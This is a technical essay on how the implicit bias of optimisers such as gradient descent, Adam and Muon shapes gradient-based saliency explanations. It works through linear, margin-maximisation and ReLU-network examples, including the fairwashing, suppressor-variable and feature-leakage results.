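# What implicit bias theory predicts about the reliability of gradient explanations

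## What a gradient explanation is and what implicit bias means

A gradient explanation ranks the parts of a machine-learning model's input by how much a small change in each would change the model's output. People use these rankings to find out which pixels of a scan, or which entries in a loan application, led to a neural network's prediction. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The two subjects developed largely separately, but they are connected because the gradient of a trained model depends on which solution the training reached.

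### The gradient and its variants

A classification network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. Let f(x) be the logit of the predicted class at an input x with coordinates x₁, x₂, … (the brightness of each pixel, for example). The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …. A gradient explanation ranks the coordinates by the absolute values of these derivatives.

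Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to large image classifiers and called the results saliency maps. They began with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that expansion are the input gradient. They expected pixels with large derivatives to show where the object was, which is a hypothesis about trained networks and does not follow from the Taylor expansion. They had some evidence for it. Boxes drawn from the maps of a network trained only on image labels had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had more supervision.

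Three variants are common:

- Input times gradient is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.
- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, is the average gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (often a black image) to x, and multiply coordinate i of the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The resulting scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

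People who use these methods assume, often without saying so, that coordinates with larger gradients matter more to the model's prediction than coordinates with smaller ones. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) states this assumption explicitly. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one "the network is 'looking at.'"

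### Four meanings of relevance

Whether the assumption holds depends on what "matter" means, and at least four meanings are in use.

Local sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes when one coordinate changes slightly and the others stay fixed. By definition, the input gradient gives exactly this rate for each coordinate, so any claim that raw gradients fail as explanations must concern one of the other meanings.

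A used feature is a property of the input whose change alters the trained model's decision. The gradient measures only the local rate of change, so it can mislead when the change needed is large. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet moving x back to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 give x a score of 1. A gradient can also be large for a feature that the model does not use. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives for a single pixel along a path between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The derivatives swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

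An available feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the data, whether or not the model uses it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes much the same distinction for Shapley values, a different way of dividing credit among inputs. An applicant who wants to know why a model made its prediction needs an explanation of the model, while a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease needs to know which features are informative in the data.

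A model can use a coordinate that predicts nothing on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂ is independent of the label y. The model x₁ + x₂ recovers y exactly because x₂ cancels the nuisance term in x₁. Its gradient is (1, 1), which gives both coordinates equal weight. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. In a noisier example from the same paper, x₁ is the label plus noise of standard deviation s₁, and x₂ is pure noise of standard deviation s₂ that has correlation c with the noise in x₁. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight c·s₁/s₂ times as large as the weight on x₁, ignoring sign. When that ratio exceeds one, the gradient ranks the uninformative coordinate first.

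Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion, since the output x₁ + x₂ = y is statistically independent of x₂. The disagreement is about what counts as a change in x₂. Editing x₂ in the input while holding x₁ fixed changes the output, but when x₂ changes in the world, x₁ shifts by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. Gradients measure only the effect of the edit, and in that sense the model does use x₂.

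An instance-specific feature is one that determines the label of the particular input being explained. Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, to isolate such features. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half, which determines the class, and an uninformative pattern in the other. The digit is at the top or the bottom at random, so both halves matter across the dataset, but only the half with the digit matters in any one image. They call it feature leakage when an explanation also highlights the other half.

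### Many solutions with zero training error

Modern networks usually have far more adjustable parameters than training examples. With n parameters and d examples, a perfect fit means solving d equations in n unknowns, which normally leaves n − d degrees of freedom, or 950,000 for a network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a version of this for networks with smooth activation functions. After at most an arbitrarily small change to the data, the parameter settings with zero error, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Cooper also proved that they do exist for a class of feedforward networks, provided the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

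Much of this freedom does not affect explanations. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, gradients depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network implements it. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the input gradients. An explanation can change, however, if the function changes away from the training points, even if its values at those points stay the same.

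All these solutions have the same training loss, so the algorithm determines which one training reaches. Gradient descent starts from some setting of the parameters and takes repeated steps downhill. Where it ends depends on the starting point, the path it takes and how the parameters enter the model.

For linear regression with squared loss, we can work out exactly which solution training reaches. Every step moves the weight vector by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. Zhao (2026) uses this in *From Approximation to Emergence* to prove that if gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) starts from zero weights and reaches zero error, it ends at the zero-error solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Vardi's (2022) survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that from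 any other start it ends at the zero-error solution nearest to where it began.

### Two coordinates that always agree

Suppose every example has two coordinates that both equal the label, x₁ = x₂ = y, and the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model fits the data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, as with the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2), (5, −4) and (1000, −999). All these models make identical predictions on the training data and on any test data where the two coordinates are equal. But each model's gradient is its weight vector, so in a gradient explanation only x₁ matters for the first model, only x₂ matters for the second, and both matter equally for the third.

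Each gradient correctly describes its own model. A model with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂, but it would be wrong to conclude that x₂ does not predict the label, since both features are available in the data. Input times gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do not prevent this mistake, because at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) they all return the same pair of weights as the gradient.

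The pair of weights that training produces depends on their starting values and on the parameterisation. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, w₁ and w₂ change at the same rate because they multiply identical inputs, so their difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value while their sum goes to 1. If the program instead stores each weight as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and runs gradient flow on the u's, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, as Zhao shows. With identical inputs, this keeps the ratio w₁/w₂ fixed.

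| How the weights are stored | Starting weights | Gradient after training |
|---|---|---|
| directly | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| directly | (0.6, −0.4) | (1, 0) |
| directly | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| directly | (0.09, 0.01) | (0.54, 0.46) |
| as squares | (0.09, 0.01) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The last two rows have the same data, loss and starting function, but one explanation gives the two inputs nearly equal credit and the other gives x₁ nine times the credit of x₂. Zhao describes a related case in which whether an input gets any weight depends on the parameterisation. For a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and label 1, direct training from zero gives weights (1/5, 2/5), while the squared version started from very small equal weights approaches (0, 1/2). Zhao writes about weights and does not discuss explanations, but in a linear model the gradient equals the weights.

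In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show how much someone could change a model's gradient without changing its decisions. In their example, a bank scores applicants with weight 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. It then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Adding 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score adds zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender goes from the largest component to the smallest in magnitude. More generally, they prove that if the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the input space, then for any classifier with bounded derivatives there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface and has nearly any gradient we choose.

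Anders and colleagues write that training leaves these directions undetermined. The training loss does, but the algorithm still arrives at a particular model. Among all linear models that give each applicant the bank's original score, the one with the smallest weights has gradient (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). By Zhao's lemma, gradient flow from zero on a squared loss with those scores as targets would reach this model, in which gender still has the largest gradient component. The theorem establishes that misleading models exist, but working out whether ordinary training produces them requires a theory of which model training selects.

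The random starting point also affects explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to both has to change between them, so it is not stable. For interchangeable features, they put the chance of a flip on retraining as high as one half. Most of their experiments concern decision trees and Shapley-based scores, but the two-coordinate model behaves the same way. If its starting weights are small, random and independent, the final gradient is always close to (1/2, 1/2), but each coordinate is equally likely to rank first, so retraining can reverse the ranking while barely changing the gradient.

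### What the theorems are about

Implicit bias research began by asking why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) suggested that training might keep some norm of the weights small even when the training objective does not require it. Vardi still gives generalisation as the primary motivation and names two further uses, explaining why small perturbations fool networks so easily and reconstructing private training data from a trained network, but does not list gradient explanations. Later work has extended the privacy use. For example, *ImpMIA* (2025) applies the theory to determine whether a given example was in the training set.

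*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines implicit bias as the tendency to find solutions that generalise well. This definition doesn't suit gradient explanations, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) give different explanations but generalise equally well as long as the two coordinates agree. The relevant definition for gradients is the neutral one in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a preference that selects among models that fit the data exactly.

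For nonlinear models, applying these theorems to explanations takes an extra step. Many of the theorems describe the parameters that training reaches, but a gradient explanation depends on the function those parameters define, and Vardi warns that getting from the parameters to the function is not trivial. Even the parameters sometimes have no simple description. For a single ReLU neuron trained from zero initialisation with squared loss, there is no non-trivial function of the weights that training always minimises, although the norm of the weights it reaches is at most twice the smallest possible. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) derives exact expressions for one or two neurons, under conditions that include sufficiently high-dimensional data.

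Most theory that deals directly with gradient explanations focuses on questions other than which of many perfect fits gradient descent selects. For example, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, analyse how the sharp transitions of ReLU networks make gradients noisy and how much smoothing reduces faithfulness. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, also study how the noise level in methods such as SmoothGrad can lead to inconsistent explanations. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) said that how model gradients can come to line up with the directions in which data vary was "essentially unexplored".

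Shah and colleagues proved one of the few results that connect implicit bias to gradient explanations. They started with an existing theorem that gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if it converges, leads to a maximum-margin classifier. They then derived the input gradient of such a classifier on a simplified BlockMNIST.

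## Margin maximisation in linear models

Linear classifiers are the simplest place to connect implicit bias to explanations. A linear model's input gradient is its weight vector, so any theorem about the direction of the trained weights also applies to the gradient explanation. In the central theorem, from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear model can classify the data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, whatever weights it starts from. They do not discuss explanations, but their result implies that a linear model's gradient explanation converges to the same direction.

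### The theorem and why it holds

Let the examples be xₙ with labels yₙ = ±1, and let the model's score be w·x. It helps to write zₙ = yₙxₙ, so that the model classifies example n correctly when w·zₙ is positive. The data are linearly separable if some w makes all these products positive, in which case infinitely many directions do. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−w·zₙ)). Soudry and colleagues show that with a small enough step size the weights after t steps are

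w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector, in ordinary Euclidean (L2) length, with ŵ·zₙ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. Finding the shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 is the same problem as finding the weights of fixed length with the largest minimum score, which is why ŵ has the maximum margin.

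The argument has four steps:

1. The weights grow without limit. Each example pushes w in the direction zₙ with strength 1/(1 + exp(w·zₙ)). All these pushes have a positive component along any separating vector, so they cannot cancel. Gradient descent with a small step size nevertheless drives the total push to zero, and this can only happen if every score w·zₙ goes to infinity.
2. The examples nearest the boundary take over. For large scores the strength is close to exp(−w·zₙ). If one example's score is twice another's, its push becomes negligible in comparison as both scores grow. Eventually almost all movement comes from the examples with the smallest scores, the support vectors.
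3. The starting point stops mattering, because it is a fixed vector and the weights are growing. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.
4. Together with the margin constraints, this is exactly the set of first-order (KKT) conditions for the shortest-vector problem. That problem is convex, so a vector that meets the conditions solves it.

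This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof establishes. The logarithm comes from the support vectors. If their scores are log t, each contributes to the gradient with weight 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over the steps grows like log t.

In the limit, the gradient explanation of a linear model is a weighted sum of the training examples closest to the boundary. Deleting any other example would not change it. The explanation is also the same for every input, so it cannot identify instance-specific features.

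### How long the explanation takes to settle

The training loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the direction of w(t) and that of ŵ shrinks only as 1/log t. Vardi notes that the number of steps needed to reduce this gap to ε is exponential in 1/ε.

A model with a single training example, z = (1, 2), shows how this can affect a ranking. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), so x₂ should end up with twice the importance of x₁. Suppose training starts from the weights (3, −1), which already classify the example correctly. Every step adds a multiple of (1, 2). When the loss has fallen to 0.01, the weights are about (3.7, 0.4), and x₁ appears more than eight times as important as x₂. At a loss of one in a million, they are about (5.6, 4.1), and x₁ still ranks first. The two weights become equal only when the loss is below 10⁻⁹, which takes about 260 million steps at step size 1. Starting from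 zero avoids the problem here, but with several examples, convergence to the maximum-margin direction is generally slow from any starting point.

Slow convergence matters less for accuracy than for explanations. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that the model has a large enough margin on enough of the data to generalise well long before its direction converges. This doesn't help someone reading a gradient explanation, because the explanation depends on the direction itself.

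Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the length of the last layer's weights doubled. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. The usual rule of stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended training near the beginning. The experiment did not measure explanations, and the theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training one layer after the pattern of active ReLU units has stopped changing. But the experiment suggests that networks stopped by this rule can be far from the solution the theory describes, and that their gradients may still be changing.

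### How the optimiser changes the explanation

Gradient descent favours weights with a small L2 norm because, among all steps of a given Euclidean length, it takes the one that reduces the loss fastest. Measuring step length with another norm gives another algorithm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) lists the two standard cases. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its derivative, is steepest descent in the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value). Coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest derivative, is steepest descent in the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

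In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that steepest descent in any norm reaches the maximum margin for that norm. Their theorem holds for the exponential loss, exp(−w·zₙ), with bounded step sizes and any starting point. No such result holds for the squared loss, where they found that the solution can depend on the step size.

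Suppose all the data have the form x = y(1, 2), so that a margin of 1 requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the two weights in the proportion 1:2, sign descent moves them equally, and coordinate descent moves only w₂. These are also the smallest weights in the three norms:

| Optimiser | Norm | Weights with margin 1 | Gradient ratio | Input times gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
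| Gradient descent | L2 | (1/5, 2/5) | 1:2 | 1:4 |
| Sign descent | L∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 1:1 | 1:2 |
| Coordinate descent | L1 | (0, 1/2) | 0:1 | 0:1 |

The three models make the same predictions on all such data, but one explanation gives the coordinates equal importance and another gives x₁ no importance. At the input (3, −1), which never occurs in the data, the first two models predict the positive class and the third predicts the negative class.

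The differences are greater with many coordinates. Suppose there are n examples, d > n coordinates, and a unique maximum-margin solution. By linear programming, the L1 solution has at most n non-zero weights, while at least d − n + 1 weights in the L∞ solution tie for the largest absolute value. For 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, the L1 explanation would highlight at most 1,000 pixels, and the L∞ explanation would rank at least 9,001 pixels equal first. Such a ranking is nearly useless, and small departures from the limit would determine the order of the tied pixels.

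#### Adam

These ties matter because Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, resembles sign descent. It divides a running average of each weight's derivative by the square root of a running average of the squared derivative. When the derivative changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, whatever the derivative's size. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam reaches the maximum L∞ margin on separable data. They assume that every step uses the whole dataset, that the learning rate decays, and that Adam's stability constant, which prevents division by zero and is usually 10⁻⁸, is set to zero. For most of the learning-rate schedules they consider, the margin converges at a polynomial rate, much faster than under gradient descent.

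The small constant in Adam's denominator changes the solution Adam eventually reaches. Once the derivatives are much smaller than the constant, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, and earlier work showed that it then converges to the L2 solution. Which solution describes a real model therefore depends on when training stops. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Adam with the usual constant was still close to the L∞ margin after a million steps, on a dataset they picked from ten because its L2 and L∞ solutions differed most. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the L∞ theorem to more than two classes. In its experiments, Adam with a non-zero constant first approached the L∞ solution and later turned towards the L2 one.

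Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long Adam takes to turn from the L∞ solution towards the L2 solution. With constant ε and a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, Adam's steps begin to resemble those of gradient descent after on the order of (log 1/ε)² steps. By then the weights are large, and changing their direction requires a movement comparable to their size, but the distance travelled grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Reaching a given L2 accuracy therefore takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. In their experiments with the smallest ε, 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained after the steps had come to resemble gradient descent. The L∞ solution is therefore the better guide to explanations of linear models trained with full-batch Adam and a small ε, even though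 it is not the final limit.

Most training uses small batches, however, and this can remove the L∞ preference. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step and no stability constant. They proved that it reaches the L2 solution when all coordinates within each example have the same absolute value, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate meets certain conditions. One of their datasets consists of (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with positive labels. Solving the two margin problems for these examples gives L2 weights in the proportion 19:13:11:5, whereas in every L∞ solution the first two weights are equal. Changing only the batch size can therefore determine whether the first coordinate has a clearly larger weight than the second or the same weight. On other data, single-example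 Adam can approach the L∞ solution or one that matches neither norm. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, gets arbitrarily close to the L∞ margin at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1.

#### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices that has become popular for training large language models. In its idealised form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions) to one. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value, and Fan and colleagues proved that such descent maximises the spectral margin. Real implementations approximate this operation with a few steps of a polynomial iteration and add a small stability constant. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with these two changes Muon ends at the same solution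 as gradient descent in linear classification, again because its steps become proportional to the gradient once the gradient is tiny.

Their example has a single training input, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent gives the first diagonal entry twice the weight of the second, and idealised Muon gives them equal weight. The ranking can also depend on the stability constant, which most users never look at. Without it, and with the usual five polynomial steps, the first entry gets between 5/9 and 3/4 of the weight of the second, which reverses the ranking.

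All these theorems concern linear models. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis of steepest descent to homogeneous networks, but Adam's behaviour in nonlinear networks also depends on which features the network learns.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe and colleagues' suppressor variables pose a different problem, which changing the optimiser does not fix. Let x = (y + n, n), where the label y and the nuisance n are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. As in the earlier example, the second coordinate is independent of the label but cancels the nuisance in the first. The first coordinate is zero half the time, and a zero alone gives no information about the label.

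Multiplying each input by its label leaves two cases, (2, 1) when n = y and (0, −1) when n = −y. Weights (a, b) classify both correctly when 2a + b > 0 and b < 0. Every perfect linear classifier without an intercept must therefore give n a negative weight, with magnitude strictly between zero and twice the weight on the first coordinate. The training algorithm determines where in that range the weight falls. A margin of 1 requires b ≤ −1 and 2a + b ≥ 1, so a ≥ 1. The vector (1, −1) minimises the magnitudes of both weights, so it is the maximum-margin solution in L2, L∞ and L1 alike. Its gradient explanation gives the two coordinates equal importance.

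The slow convergence is visible here too. Gradient descent from zero, with step size 1 on the average logistic loss, gives these weights:

| Steps | Weights | Importance of n relative to first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.77, −0.12) | 0.15 |
| 10 | (1.76, −1.07) | 0.61 |
| 100 | (4.0, −3.4) | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.3, −12.7) | 0.96 |

At the first step, all examples have equal weight in the gradient, so each coordinate's weight is proportional to the average of that coordinate times the label, which is zero for n. If training stopped there, the explanation would match how informative each coordinate is about the label by itself, but the model would give half the examples a score of exactly zero. From the second step onwards, the model classifies every example correctly, but the importance of n keeps rising.

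As before, the final explanation is correct about used features, and it misleads about available features only if a reader concludes that n predicts the label by itself. Implicit bias determines how prominent n looks, but it does not cause that misreading, since every perfect classifier of this kind has to use n.

### Logits and probabilities

The gradient discussed so far is that of the score, or logit. Some people differentiate the predicted probability instead, and margin maximisation affects the two gradients differently. With two classes, the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) and its gradient is p(1 − p)w. As training continues, w grows like ŵ log t, so the logit gradient gets longer while its direction converges. But p approaches 0 or 1 on every training example, and p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than w grows, so the probability gradient shrinks towards zero. At a support vector it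 is roughly ŵ (log t)/t.

After a million steps, ignoring the remainder term, the logit gradient is about 13.8ŵ at every input. The probability gradient is about 0.000014ŵ at a support vector and a million times smaller at an example with twice the margin. In single-precision arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. The computed gradient can then be zero for every feature, and the resulting blank explanation shows only that the model is confident.

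With two classes, the probability gradient for any one input is the logit gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every coordinate, so both gradients rank the features identically, unless rounding error changes the order. The rankings can differ when gradients are averaged over many inputs in a nonlinear model, because the gradient's direction varies between inputs and the few inputs near the decision boundary dominate the average of the probability gradients.

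With more than two classes, the probability gradient and the logit gradient can give different feature rankings even for a single input. The gradient of class k's probability is p_k Σⱼ pⱼ(w_k − wⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight vector of class j. When one rival class is much more likely than the other rivals, this gradient points along the difference between that class's weights and class k's. The logit gradient is w_k alone, including any part that all classes share. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes every logit gradient but no probability, and so leaves the training loss unchanged. Gradient descent also determines this shared part, because its updates to the class weights always sum to zero. The shared part therefore keeps its starting value, and its relative size shrinks as the weights grow.

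## Margin maximisation in ReLU networks and features from other examples

Different inputs activate different neurons in a ReLU network, so its gradient, unlike a linear model's, could show which feature carries the label in a particular image. But in several settings, training produces neurons that each respond to many features, and the gradient then highlights features that matter in other examples but are absent from this one. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about this effect, which is called feature leakage. Most of the other theory is about robustness to small perturbations, and its consequences for explanations are inferred rather than proved.

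### Convergence to a KKT point

The central theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. A two-layer network is homogeneous even if its hidden layer has biases. Skip connections break homogeneity, as do biases in most deeper networks.

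Let f(θ; x) be the score of a network with parameters θ, and let the labels be yᵢ = ±1. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow on the logistic loss. They proved that once the total training loss falls below log 2, which is only possible if the network classifies every example correctly, the loss goes to zero and the parameters grow without limit. Any direction that θ approaches is the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

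minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved that θ settles on a single direction under a mild technical condition that standard layers satisfy. Without this condition, the direction can circle forever.

The proof uses a smoothed version of the margin, log(1/loss) divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li show that once the loss is below the threshold, this quantity never decreases, and that it rises whenever the direction of θ changes. Since it cannot exceed the largest possible margin, the direction must barely change relative to the growth of the weights at many moments, and at those moments θ is close to a KKT point.

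Unlike in the linear case, a KKT point need not have the largest margin, and Lyu and Li point out that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent ends at a point with a smaller margin. Their theorem also requires infinitely small steps for ReLU networks, because the version for ordinary gradient descent assumes a smooth activation function.

Parameter growth does not affect feature rankings, because scaling θ in a homogeneous network multiplies every component of the input gradient by the same number. If the direction of θ converges, we can therefore expect the explanation to converge. Ji and Telgarsky list convergence of saliency maps among the consequences of their results, but only for networks with smoother gradients than plain ReLU networks. In a two-layer ReLU network, the saliency map still converges if the limiting gradient is non-zero and the input does not lie exactly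 on a neuron's threshold.

### The gradient as a sum of training inputs

The KKT conditions also determine what the gradient is made of. Consider a two-layer network

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight vⱼ. Let aⱼ(x) be 1 if neuron j is active at x and 0 if it is not. (Exactly at the threshold, the conditions allow any value in between.) Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, write the stationarity condition, the main part of the KKT conditions, as

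wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ aⱼ(xᵢ) xᵢ.

The coefficients λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero unless example i attains the margin, meaning that its score yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1. Each neuron's weights are therefore a combination of the margin-attaining examples that activate it.

This is a statement about parameters, but a short derivation turns it into one about explanations. The input gradient at x is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the neurons active at x. Substituting the condition gives

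∇f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) xᵢ, where K(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ vⱼ² aⱼ(x) aⱼ(xᵢ).

So the explanation is a weighted sum of margin-attaining training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The factor K(x, xᵢ) is the sum of vⱼ² over the neurons active at both x and the training input xᵢ. The same substitution works for deeper fully connected networks if K(x, xᵢ) is instead the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the first layer's pre-activations, taken at x and at xᵢ, in which case K can be negative.

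If every neuron is active on every input, K is constant and the gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model. If x shares neurons only with training inputs that contain the same feature, the gradient shows only that feature. Leakage occurs between these extremes, when x shares neurons with training inputs that contain features absent from x.

### The feature leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified version of BlockMNIST, their dataset in which each image has a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other. Each input consists of d blocks of equal length. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains y·u, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains random noise of length at most η, with η < 1/(10d). The last d/2 blocks contain only noise.

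The model is a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, and both layers are trained with the logistic loss. Chizat and Bach proved that such training leads to a maximum-margin classifier if it converges. Building on this theorem, Shah and colleagues proved that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient, at every input, has the same non-zero length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in all the others. The gradient is therefore no larger in the block that contains the signal than in blocks that contain only noise in this input but carry the signal in others.

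The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training produces it. Other classifiers might have the same margin. Shah and colleagues state the theorem for the gradient of the loss, which ranks the coordinates of a single input in the same order as the logit gradient.

The classifier in their proof has only two distinct neurons. Both depend only on the total signal in the first d/2 blocks, so the network's output does not depend on which block the signal came from.

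#### Ten coordinates

Suppose there are ten blocks of one coordinate each, with u = 1 and no noise. Every input is then zero except for a single +1 or −1 among the first five coordinates, and the sign is the label. Scaled to a margin of 1, the classifier is

f(x) = ½ReLU(s + 1) − ½ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

The network's gradient always points along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). At the input (1, 0, 0, …), the signal coordinate gets one fifth of the total gradient, and four coordinates that are zero get the rest. When Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on this dataset, the networks classified every test example correctly and gave the five coordinates equal weight. A linear model gives the same explanation because its gradient cannot change from one input to another, but a ReLU network's gradient can.

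One alternative uses a separate pair of neurons for each coordinate, one that is active when the coordinate is +1 and one when it is −1. Slightly negative biases keep all the other neurons inactive, so the gradient highlights only the signal coordinate. But for this network to give every example a score of at least 1, the squares of its parameters must add up to more than 20, compared with about 4.9 for the two shared neurons. Margin maximisation favours small parameters, so it favours the network with shared neurons.

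In this noise-free case, the KKT conditions force some leakage at any width, even if training does not reach the largest margin. Shah and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the stationarity condition:

1. For each of the ten possible inputs, the label times the input is 1 in one of the first five coordinates and 0 elsewhere. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore has no negative incoming weights.
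2. The condition for the bias is the same as for the weights, with xᵢ replaced by 1. Positive examples raise this neuron's bias and negative examples lower it.
3. Suppose the bias were zero or negative. Any negative example that contributed to the weights would then leave the neuron inactive, and so could not contribute. Only positive examples would remain, and they would make the bias positive.
4. The bias must therefore be positive, so the neuron is active on all five positive inputs, whichever coordinate carries the signal.

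At any positive input, the gradient then has a positive component in each of the five coordinates. If one component were zero, the conditions would imply that the score does not depend on that coordinate, and the network could not separate the two examples that differ only in it. The same reasoning applies to negative inputs. The argument does not show that the five components are equal, and it does not cover noisy data.

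### BlockMNIST and a control

On BlockMNIST itself, Shah and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron and a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with skip connections. Both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Zeroing every pixel in the uninformative half almost never changed a prediction, yet the gradients highlighted both halves.

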